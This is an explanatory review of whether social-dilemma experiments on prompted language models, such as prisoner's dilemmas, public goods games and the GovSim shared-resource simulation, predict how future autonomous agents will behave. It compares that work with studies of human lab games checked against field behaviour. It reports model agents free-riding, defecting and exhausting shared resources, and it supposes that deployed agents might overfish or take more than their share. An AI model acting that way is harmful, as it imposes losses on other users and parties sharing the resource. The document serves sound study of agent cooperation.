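# Do social-dilemma experiments on prompted language models predict how future autonomous agents will behave?

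## The games, the agents and what a prediction would have to get right

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Examples include fishing fleets that share a stock of cod and neighbours who would each like somebody else to pay for the street lights. Economists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas for decades by having people play simple games in laboratories. Since about 2023, AI researchers have run the same games on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by predicting huge amounts of human writing. A researcher describes the game in words, the model answers with a move, and the researcher records the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which the model takes the action the experimenters label cooperative.

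Most of the people who run these experiments care about more than the games. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect AI assistants to act increasingly on behalf of users, and point out that assistants which each serve their own user competently can still produce poor results for everyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that models trained to reason at length before answering often gave less to a common fund than other models did, and drew lessons for anyone deploying agents where collaboration has to last. The inference is roughly that if a model cooperates or defects in a text game, and firms build agents on that model or its successors, those agents will do the same when they trade, bid or share a resource with one another.

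That inference assumes that behavior in a game carries over to a job, and that the behavior of today's model carries over to the next one. Both are assumptions about external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it, and either can be true when the other is false.

### Three games

The prisoner's dilemma is the oldest and simplest of the games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave to language models, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate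 and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none.

Defecting earns 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation because it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 2. Any game whose four payoffs fall in the same order is a prisoner's dilemma, so the label covers games with quite different incentives to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, another common choice, defecting against a cooperator earns two extra points rather than one. Cooperation rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

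The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor *α*, which is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players *N*, then divides it equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. A player who starts with *e* tokens and contributes *c* ends up with (*e* − *c*) + *α* × (total contributions) / *N*.

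Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6 in an experiment that also let players pay to reward or punish one another. If all seven contribute everything, the fund grows from 140 tokens to 224 and each player receives 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other six contribute everything, the fund grows from 120 to 192 and each player receives about 27.4, which leaves the free-rider with about 47.4.

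| What the seven players do | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Six contribute, one keeps everything | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| One contributes, six keep everything | 4.6 | 24.6 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

Players are tempted to keep their tokens because each token contributed becomes 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it. The giver loses about 77% of each token, whatever the others do. If all the players reason this way and contribute nothing, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 each would have if everyone contributed everything.

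Contributions vary in size, so whether a player counts as cooperating depends on the experimenter's cutoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classify players who contribute 15 or more tokens as high contributors and those who contribute 5 or fewer as free-riders, so a model that contributes 10 tokens every round is neither.

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of adding to a fund. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season grows by half, up to the lake's limit of 100. The fishers can together take about 33 tonnes every season indefinitely, since the remaining 67 grow back to 100. A fisher who takes an extra tonne keeps all of it, but everyone shares the loss to next season's stock. Each player's choices therefore affect how much is available later, unlike in a plain public goods game, where each round begins with fresh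 tokens. In some other common-pool games, players request amounts and all get nothing if the requests exceed the stock. Restraint can then be in a player's own interest, and the difficulty is coordinating on who takes how much. A model may do badly in such a game because it misjudges what the others will request, not because it is selfish.

### Why repetition can make cooperation rational

Everything above concerns a game played once. If the same two players meet again, each can punish a defection later. How this affects their choices depends on what they know about when the game will end. If they know which round is last, defection is the best move in that round because it can't be punished later. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in the second-to-last round will affect the last one, and defection is best in the second-to-last round too. The same reasoning applies to each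 earlier round, back to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people seldom play this way, and in long games of fixed length they behave much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the final few rounds.

The argument starts from a known last round, so it doesn't apply when the end is uncertain. Experimenters create that uncertainty with a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. Tewolde and colleagues set it at 0.8, which gives five rounds on average. Suppose both players adopt grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. With the 3, 2, 1 and 0 payoffs, a player who cooperates throughout expects 2 points in each of five rounds, or 10 in all. A player who instead defects at once gets 3 points in the first round and expects 1 point in each of four more, or 7 in all.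 Even an entirely selfish player therefore does better by cooperating. The two totals are equal, at 4 points each, when the continuation probability is 0.5. Below that, defecting at once earns more.

Cooperation is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium at any continuation probability, so theory alone does not determine which outcome will occur. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments with people and found that cooperation was more likely when it could be supported in equilibrium.

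This makes cooperation rates harder to interpret. A model that defects in a single-round game may just have correctly calculated that defecting earns more points, especially if the experimenter told it to earn points, and a model that cooperates in a repeated game may be just as self-interested. Neither result alone shows a disposition that the model would carry into other work.

### Prompted agents and autonomous agents

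A prompted agent is a released language model that reads the rules of a game in text and chooses a move, with no training on that game. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, each of seven agents received the rules, its own history over the previous five rounds and anonymized data on the other players, and replied with a decision and a short justification. A program then calculated the payoffs and added them to the next prompt, and the game ran for 15 rounds. The agent has no other contact with the world and remembers only the text that the program includes in its prompt.

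Some designs are simpler. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026), the model plays a hospital manager who either transfers a batch of emergency supplies to another hospital or keeps it, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers wrote 40 variants of the situation and put each to two models ten times. No request included any conversational history, so each "agent" gave only one reply. The design is suited to studying how wording affects a choice, but it cannot show how an agent behaves after a partner defects.

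An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory, with little human direction. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a firm reads messages, compares offers, places orders and keeps notes that it rereads weeks later. It may deal with a supplier's agent hundreds of times. It isn't given a payoff table and may never encounter the word "cooperate", so it has to notice for itself that it shares a warehouse slot or a supplier's goodwill with others. Its mistakes cost money, and its tendencies come from both its training and the firm's instructions.

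Four gaps separate the two kinds of agent.

*Episode length.* The experiments described so far run from a single decision to 15 rounds. Over a long task, small tendencies can compound and an agent can lose track of an agreement. Long tasks also raise the problem of how many past rounds an agent can see when it decides, known as the history limit. Tewolde and colleagues showed their models three past rounds.

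Experimenters often write the model's motive into the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) instead varied social value orientation, the psychological term for how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out of the prompt. A motive stated in one sentence of a prompt may be much easier to displace than one built in by training. The gap is narrower for commercial agents, however, because they will have instructions too. An operator might tell a purchasing agent to get the lowest price whatever it takes, which is close to what the experimenters did.

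The points in these games have no real consequences, and a model trained on descriptions of thousands of experiments may well recognise that it is in one. Calling the points emergency supplies doesn't make the stakes real. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are more careful about this than their abstract suggests. In their ethics statement, they warn against reading the behaviour as evidence of "autonomous intent or moral reasoning".

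A language model first learns to imitate human writing, in which people discuss fairness, keep promises and explain the prisoner's dilemma to students. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma out of four games, and suspected that its simplicity or its frequency in the training text might be the reason. Habits learned from text may not last if post-training, which covers all training after a model has learned to predict text, comes to reward agents for what they earn. Older research on learning algorithms, which Tewolde and colleagues review, suggests that agents tend to defect when they learn independently in one-round dilemmas. Customer choice could also push agents towards defection, since users will tend to switch to whichever agent gets them more.

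None of the four gaps refutes an experiment, because laboratory settings always differ from the world, and a difference matters only if it changes what the experiment was supposed to predict.

### Level, ranking, direction, mechanism

There are four such things, and papers in this field often slide from one to another.

The *level* is the cooperation rate itself. A prediction of the level would be that if a model cooperates 70% of the time in an experiment, agents built on it will do so about 70% of the time. Supporting that claim would require measuring the same kind of behaviour in a long task or in deployment, with an agreed definition of a cooperative act, and finding a similar rate. The level is the hardest thing to predict because it depends on so much, from the size of the payoffs to the version of the model. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*,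 two players can either pass or take 75% of a resource and end the game. GPT-5.4-Nano took it almost every time, while GPT-5.1 never did in the variant that ends with an even split. The researchers note how suddenly behaviour changed between successive OpenAI models and suggest that a correction for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, may be one reason. Small changes of wording hardly affected the results, but one model's results did not predict those of closely related models.

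The *ranking* is the order of the models. Suppose three models cooperate 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in a game, and 30%, 20% and 10% of the time in a long task. The game results are far too high as predictions of the level, but they predict the ranking correctly, which may be enough for a firm choosing between suppliers.

The *direction* is whether cooperation rises or falls when a condition changes. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó found strong evidence that people cooperate more when the continuation probability is higher. To show that such a finding transfers, a researcher has to vary the same condition in both settings and see cooperation move the same way, though the rates need not match. Findings don't automatically transfer even from people to models playing the same game. When Tewolde and colleagues tried continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the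 repeated prisoner's dilemma, their models' cooperation did not respond. However, all three values are above 0.5, where grim trigger becomes worthwhile, so the test did not cross the threshold where the largest change is expected in theory. Direction is probably the most useful thing to predict for anyone designing a marketplace or protocol for agents, because designers control the conditions but mostly not the models.

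The *mechanism* is the cause of the behaviour. Groups of models can behave like groups of people through a different mechanism. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) ran nine open-weight models, which anyone may download, through a networked prisoner's dilemma that a large group of people had played before. The models matched people as a group but not as individuals. A group-level match like this offers little assurance that the match will hold once conditions change, since different causes can respond differently to the same change.

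Evidence about mechanism is also the easiest to overrate. Tewolde et al. and Guzman Piedrahita et al. both used a language model to sort the reasons that agents gave for their moves. Stated reasons are useful for forming a guess, but a model can write a fluent justification that played no part in its choice. A better test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. For instance, if a model defects because it has recognised a textbook game, it should act differently when the same payoffs come with an unfamiliar story.

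*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that its agents split into two types, roughly egoists and altruists, and concludes that these tendencies are intrinsic to the models because the split held across all the prompt variations. That stability is evidence against the result depending on one particular phrase. But every prompt described the same simulation, so the tendencies could still belong to the combination of model and game. Only tests on a different task, or at a different stage of training, could distinguish between these explanations.

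### Scoring a ranking

Of the four targets, the ranking is the most straightforward to test. A researcher measures the same models in a game and in a long task, and ranks them from most to least cooperative each time. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation for *n* models is 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*³ − *n*). It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and it averages 0 when they are unrelated.

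With eight models the divisor is 504, and the correlation must reach about 0.74 to pass the usual two-sided 5% test, which allows for agreement or reversal. The squared differences can therefore add up to at most 22. Two rankings that most people would call similar can fail this test. Suppose the most cooperative model in the game drops to fourth in the long task, the next three each move up one place, and the fifth and sixth trade places with the seventh and eighth. The squared differences then add up to 28, and the correlation is 0.67, which is too low to pass. The test would also miss a true but moderate correlation, such as 0.5, most of the time.

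A game that passes may still not be useful. Two rankings of eight models can have a correlation of 0.76 and still disagree about 6 of the 28 pairs, so a buyer who used the game to choose between two models would pick the wrong one about one time in five.

With only four models, no result can pass, because identical orders and exact reversals together turn up by chance one time in twelve. The nominal number of models also often overstates how much information they provide, since close relatives tend to behave alike. Three of the nine language-model entries that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare are a single model, o3-mini, at different reasoning settings, and two of the six in *CoopEval* are Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Ties reduce the information further. In the one-round games of *CoopEval*, nearly every model defects every time, which leaves hardly any order to correlate.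 Small samples make any remaining order less certain, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could run two of their entries only once.

A high correlation might also mean only that the game is an indirect measure of general competence. More capable models might make fewer mistakes, and so be better both at working out the advantages of cooperating in a repeated game and at keeping their agreements over a long task. To check, a researcher can compare models of similar general ability, or test whether the game predicts conduct in the long task any better than an ordinary capability benchmark does.

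## Games with people, checked against behaviour in the field

Economists have faced the same problem with human subjects. They use games to measure social preferences, meaning people's willingness to give up money for fairness or someone else's benefit. For about two decades they have argued over whether these measurements predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Some have tested this by observing the same people in a game and then at work or on the street.

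### Levitt and List's objection

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, made the best-known case for caution. They start from a person who cares about both money and doing the right thing:

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

Here *a* is the action, *v* is the size of the stakes, *n* is the strength of the social norm against the action, and *s* is how closely other people are watching. *W* is the value of the money and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. A laboratory changes *M* even when the experimenter doesn't intend it. Participants know that a researcher is recording their choices, so *s* is high. They also usually play for small sums, so they gain little by being selfish. Both conditions should make people more generous than they would be in an anonymous market with high stakes.

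There is fairly strong evidence that scrutiny affects giving in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Hoffman and colleagues, whose work Levitt and List review, found that 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. The evidence on stakes is less consistent. In one experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median share given from 40% to 20%, but in another there was no visible difference between $10 and $40.

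Context also affects how people play, and experimenters control only part of it. The defection rate in a prisoner's dilemma changes substantially depending on whether they call it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Players also bring their own context. When researchers took a public goods game to small-scale societies, the Orma in East Africa recognized it as a version of *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for a road or a school, and gave generously. Selection matters as well, because people who volunteer for experiments may be unusually eager to help the researcher, while people who last in a competitive market may be unusually interested in money.

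List first had sports-card dealers play a laboratory game in which buyers offered a price and sellers chose a quality. A seller could take a high price and still supply the worst quality. The dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, as students do, and did so again when they sold real baseball cards in the laboratory. List then sent buyers to the dealers' stalls at a card show, where the dealers did not know that anyone was studying them. Price had little to do with quality there unless the buyer could get the card checked and might come back. The dealers seem to have cared mainly about their reputations at the show, although the laboratory results alone would have suggested that they liked to repay generosity.

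Results also depended on how long the task lasted. In a field experiment by Gneezy and List, workers who received a kind of gift from their employer worked harder than others for the first few hours, but no harder over the following days. A laboratory session of about an hour would have shown only the initial extra effort.

The objection is mostly about how much people cooperate, and there it is hard to answer. It is weaker against predictions of whether a change in conditions will make people cooperate more or less. A British fruit farm paid pickers according to their relative output, so one person's hard work lowered the others' pay. Pickers held back for their colleagues' sake only when those colleagues could see them. Being watched made people more considerate on the farm, as it did in the dictator game. Levitt and List themselves suggest using theory to work out which way a laboratory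 result is likely to be biased, and recommend laboratory experiments for qualitative insights and for suggesting mechanisms.

In a 2011 reply, the experimental economist Colin Camerer argued that most experiments aim to find out how incentives, rules and information affect behavior in general, so they should not be judged by how well they forecast any one setting. He also pointed out that few of the suspect features are essential to laboratory work, since an experimenter can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or hide individual choices. He found that results generally carried over to the field when researchers had deliberately matched the laboratory task to the field task, and he disputed how strongly List's card data contradicted this.

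The first part of this reply is of little use to researchers who run games on language models to warn about deployed agents, because they are forecasting behaviour in a particular setting. Camerer's point about matching is more useful, but a generic prisoner's dilemma does not meet the condition it sets.

### The same people, measured twice

Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia whose members shared the use of a forest. They used a public goods game to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, judged by the number of young trees. One reason, according to a survey, may be that conditional cooperators spent more time patrolling for people who broke the rules.

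Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian fishers who lived off a shared fishing ground. A fisher who uses a fine net or a shrimp trap with small holes catches more today, but also takes young animals that would have grown and bred. Fishers who contributed more in a public goods game used gear with larger openings. So did patient fishers, which makes sense because overfishing reduces later catches.

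Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, ran a broader test and found almost no link between how people played the games and how they behaved in the field. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven one-round games, including two dictator games and a public goods game with £10 each. In the third, they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. As each participant left, a research assistant asked for one of five favours.

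| Request outside the laboratory | People asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them, counting a pooled measure of the three donations as a sixth outcome. One was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. About two-thirds of the correlations between one game decision and another were significant, so the games did measure something stable, but it had no visible connection with who carried the boxes.

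The samples were small enough that a test could easily miss a modest link between any one game and any one favor. With 50 people, it would detect a true correlation of 0.2 less than a third of the time. But small samples less easily explain the results as a whole, because if all 48 true correlations had been about 0.2, roughly ten or more should have reached significance.

The version published in 2019, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a review of earlier research. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, one of the 40 correlations between laboratory and field behaviour in the published analysis was significant, and none was after a correction for the number of tests. About a third of the correlations reported in the earlier studies were significant.

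### Why the fishers' games worked and the students' did not

The obvious explanation is that some games resemble the behaviour in the field more closely than others. A public goods game poses much the same problem as a shared forest or fishing ground, so players who deal with such a problem every week may bring their working habits to the game, as the Orma did. People asked to lend a stranger a phone may worry mainly that the stranger will run off with it, and nothing in a dictator game corresponds to that risk.

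However, a game's resemblance to the field setting can't fully explain how well it predicts behaviour there. Laury and Taylor, whose study Levitt and List cite, compared people's play in a public goods game with their gifts to a real public good, a charity that planted trees in a city, and found little correlation.

The quality of the field measure probably matters as well. The holes in a shrimp trap reflect how a fisher works day after day, and the state of a forest reflects years of decisions by a whole group. The London study recorded one act by each person on one afternoon, when the person might have been late for a train. Single acts are noisy measures, and noise weakens any correlation. In addition, nearly everyone asked to help with the boxes agreed, so there was little variation for a game to predict.

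The successes may partly reflect selection. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count both the Ethiopian and the Brazilian study among those that found significant links, but warn that most such studies pair one game with one field behavior, and that journals prefer positive results. Researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing what to compare. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out that researchers can easily dismiss a missing correlation by saying the game was never meant to capture that behavior, or find an analogy to explain a correlation that does appear. Of the 52 laboratory papers they reviewed from leading economics journals, 34 mentioned field settings to which the games should relate. These settings fell into 22 categories, including charity, taxation, tipping and military action.

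Researchers who test language models have the same freedom. Almost any misconduct by an agent resembles defection in some game, so finding a resemblance after an incident is weak evidence that the game predicted it. In a fair test, researchers would name the game, the task and the measure of cooperation beforehand.

### Can language models borrow the human record?

Language models learned from human writing, so the fishers' results could be evidence about models too. This would require a model to play the games as people do and for the same reasons, and people's play to be a good predictor of their behaviour in the field for the kind of task in question. The last condition holds only some of the time. The games also measure different things in fishers and models. A fisher's play may reflect years of living with a shared fishing ground, whereas a model has only read about such places and has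 since gone through post-training, which some evidence suggests makes models less like people.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence that models play like people. The researchers used 121 one-round games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points and mutual defection 5, while the points for cooperating alone and defecting alone varied. Some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperating was plainly the better choice. Three small open-weight models played each game 20 times. The researchers compared the models' pattern of cooperation across the games with the human pattern and with equilibrium play by players who care only about their own points.

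| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.50 | 0.78 | – |
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama's cooperation rose and fell with the payoffs much as people's did, with a strong correlation of 0.89. That figure should be compared with 0.78, the correlation between people's choices and equilibrium play, which assumes no human psychology. Qwen's correlation with people is about the same as equilibrium play's, at 0.79, apparently because Qwen plays close to equilibrium and people's choices partly follow the same incentives. Equilibrium play also comes closest to people's average cooperation rate, so anyone who looked only at that average would have picked the wrong account of how people play.

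Llama matched the human pattern only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues prompted it to reason in steps, had a second model discard answers with logical errors, and had that model extract the choice from the remaining answers. When they simply asked Llama for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. They had also rewritten the instructions several times to remove misunderstandings. The same procedure did not make Qwen or Mistral play like people, so it can't have created Llama's match by itself. Still, an autonomous agent has no such filter unless its operator builds one. The researchers also ran Llama on 320 new games and publicly registered its predictions so that a later experiment with people can test them.

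Models behave less like people in repeated games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published human results. In the first round of a ten-round public goods game, eight of the eleven models with usable results contributed amounts close enough to people's to count as equivalent. None matched people's contributions by the end, and none had a cooperation rate within the human range in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One-round games therefore test models in the conditions where they behave most like people, while a working agent will spend most of its time well past the first round of its interactions.

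Bin Tareaf also tried to tell whether models calculate their choices or recall them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other refuses, normally neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers anyway. He changed the rules so that a player who refused would receive 40 points, which makes it profitable to refuse anything lower. Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Another began to refuse low offers only after the change, and its minimum matched the one people usually set in the ordinary game rather than the one the new payoffs implied.

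### The same average from different causes

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* looked most closely at the individual behavior behind the average. Its networked prisoner's dilemma placed about 600 players on a grid or an irregular network, where each chose one action per round toward all their neighbors. Two neighbors who cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognize.

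The nine models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers ran the main analysis on a version of Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. The group-level match is therefore partly a result of picking the closest of nine models, and it is only approximate. Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as people's had, but on the grid it averaged 29%, compared with 37% for people. Individual Llama 4 players also differed much less from one another than people did, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17.

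The paper reports two changes of condition that show whether the model's cooperation shifts in the same direction as people's. The first was the type of network. People cooperated at similar rates on the grid and the irregular network, and so did the model, but this agreement is weak evidence because a player who ignored the network would show it too. The second was shuffling everyone's neighbors after each round. With shuffling, people's average cooperation was about 8 points lower on both networks, while the model's was 5 points lower on the grid but 5 points higher on the irregular network. The plotted trajectories come from single runs, so a gap of that size may not be reliable. Still, these results give no evidence that a model whose trajectory matches people's in one condition will respond as they do when the condition changes.

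The researchers also looked at how each player reacted to its neighbors. People were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbors had just done so. On the grid, when the model had defected in the previous round, it cooperated less as more neighbors cooperated. When it had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random narrowed some of the gaps, but the reactions still differed from people's.

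An earlier analysis had sorted the people in Barcelona into types, so they can be used to illustrate how much such differences matter when the rules change. About 17% always cooperated and 12% seemed to choose at random, while the remaining types would all defect in a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone kept to type, 23% of choices in that game would be cooperative. A population of identical agents that each cooperate with a probability of 23% would produce the same figure. If a marketplace then banned everyone who defected in a trial round, about 23 of every 100 people would remain, 17 of them reliable cooperators, and cooperation in the next round would be about 87%. Among the identical agents it would still be 23%, so testing the ban on the people would not show how it would affect the agents.

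The fate of the Ethiopian forests depended on how group members reacted to one another. Successful groups had a larger share of people who cooperated if others did and who went out to catch those who didn't. Llama 4 differed most from people in how it reacted to other players.

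## GovSim: five agents sharing a resource for twelve months

Language models have been tested in much the same position as the Brazilian fishers. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five agents harvest a shared, renewable resource for up to twelve months and talk between harvests. All five are copies of the same model (self-play). GovSim is closer to an autonomous agent's work than a payoff table is, because the agents keep memories, live with the results of earlier choices and can make agreements in ordinary language. Other researchers have since reused it as a testbed (a fixed game or simulation, with its prompts and scoring, for comparing agents).

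### A month on the lake

In the fishery version, fishers named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent receives the rules and its own memories, and all five privately and simultaneously choose how many tons to catch. If they ask for more than the lake contains, a program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time. A mayor then announces what everyone caught, the agents discuss it, and each writes down anything it wants to remember. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

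Suppose the lake holds *h* tons and the group catches *x*. The remaining *h* − *x* tons double to 2(*h* − *x*), so the stock does not shrink if the group takes at most half the fish. From a full lake, that limit is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent, and each ton caught above it reduces the next month's stock by two tons.

| Tons each agent tries to catch per month | Stock at the start of months 1, 2 and 3 | Tons each agent gets in a year |
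|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 100, 100 | 120 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40 | 32 |
| 15 | 100, 50, 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 100, 0, 0 | 20 |

If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20, the group catches 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. If the other four keep taking 10 tons each, the fifth has to stop fishing to hold the stock at 80, so it gives up 10 tons in every later month for the 10 extra it took. But if all five cut back to 6 tons each for one month, the lake recovers fully. The fifth agent then has 26 tons after two months, while the others have 16 each instead of the 20 they would have had. An agent therefore gains from overfishing if the others help restore the stock and do nothing about the overfishing afterwards.

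Piatti and colleagues wrote two more versions with the same mathematics. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to put on a 100-hectare pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river.

### Which models survived

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. Only five models ever kept a resource going for the full twelve months.

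| Model | Fishery runs survived | Pasture runs survived | Pollution runs survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7% |

Several of the others, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. All of these models are more than two years old, so the survival rates are weak evidence of how much current agents will cooperate.

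The differences between the columns matter more. Claude 3 Opus was the best of the five models on the pasture and the worst on the river. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run and the pasture in none, which is unlikely to be luck even with so few runs. A ranking that changes with the shared resource is a poor guide to how the same models would rank when sharing a warehouse. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents only need to think about fish, while the other versions involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

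The survival rate is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because agents that hardly fish at all will always survive. GPT-4o's and GPT-4-turbo's agents survived every run, but GPT-4o's caught an average of 71 tons each over the year and GPT-4-turbo's caught 109, when each agent could have caught 120 sustainably.

### Removing the discussion and stating the limit

Piatti and colleagues reran the four most successful models without the discussion phase. The share of individual catches above the sustainable amount rose by about 22 percentage points, which they take as evidence that communication is critical. Groups also lasted about a month less on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o survived every fishery run without discussion, although nearly a third of its catches were above the limit. That is possible because one agent can take too much while the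 others take less. In the river scenario, though, its average survival fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. Qwen-110B lasted longer in the fishery without discussion, 10.2 months compared with 6.6.

The agents mostly used their conversations to negotiate and share information. GPT-4-turbo labeled about 1% of the conversation as excuses or punishment. These groups kept order by agreeing on limits in advance, and seldom by confronting anyone who broke them.

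Adding one sentence to each agent's memory had a larger effect than the discussion did. Piatti and colleagues wrote that if everyone fished more than a certain number of tons, the stock would shrink the next month, and they filled in the correct number. They based this on universalization, the idea in moral philosophy of judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Survival increased by four months on average. Claude 3 Haiku, which had never survived a run, now survived all five on the lake and three on the pasture, but none on the river. Llama-3-70B survived every run on the lake and the river but still none on the pasture.

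It is hard to know which part of that sentence changed the agents' behaviour. It prompts the agent to think about everyone's behaviour, but it also contains the answer to the arithmetic problem. An agent might also read it as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Giving some agents only the number, and others only the question "what if everybody did that?", would help separate these effects.

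Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment with three runs per setup. They confirmed that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the lake with or without the added sentence, and that smaller models failed without it. They ran only the fishery, the most favourable column of the table, and did not check the other two.

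In their extensions, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was among the best performers, whereas the original study's best open-weight model had survived only a fifth of its runs. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same group, and found that strong models could lead weak ones to behave more like them. This makes it hard to infer how cooperative a model is from self-play alone. Agents that work for different firms will often run on different models, and the same model may conserve in one group and overfish in another.

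### Poor foresight or refusal to cooperate?

The fish stock can collapse because the agents don't foresee the effect of their catches, or because they foresee it and overfish anyway. If the cause is poor foresight, more capable models should conserve more. If the agents are unwilling to conserve, greater capability won't fix the problem and may just make them better at taking more than their share. The free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observed among reasoning models in public goods games looks more like unwillingness.

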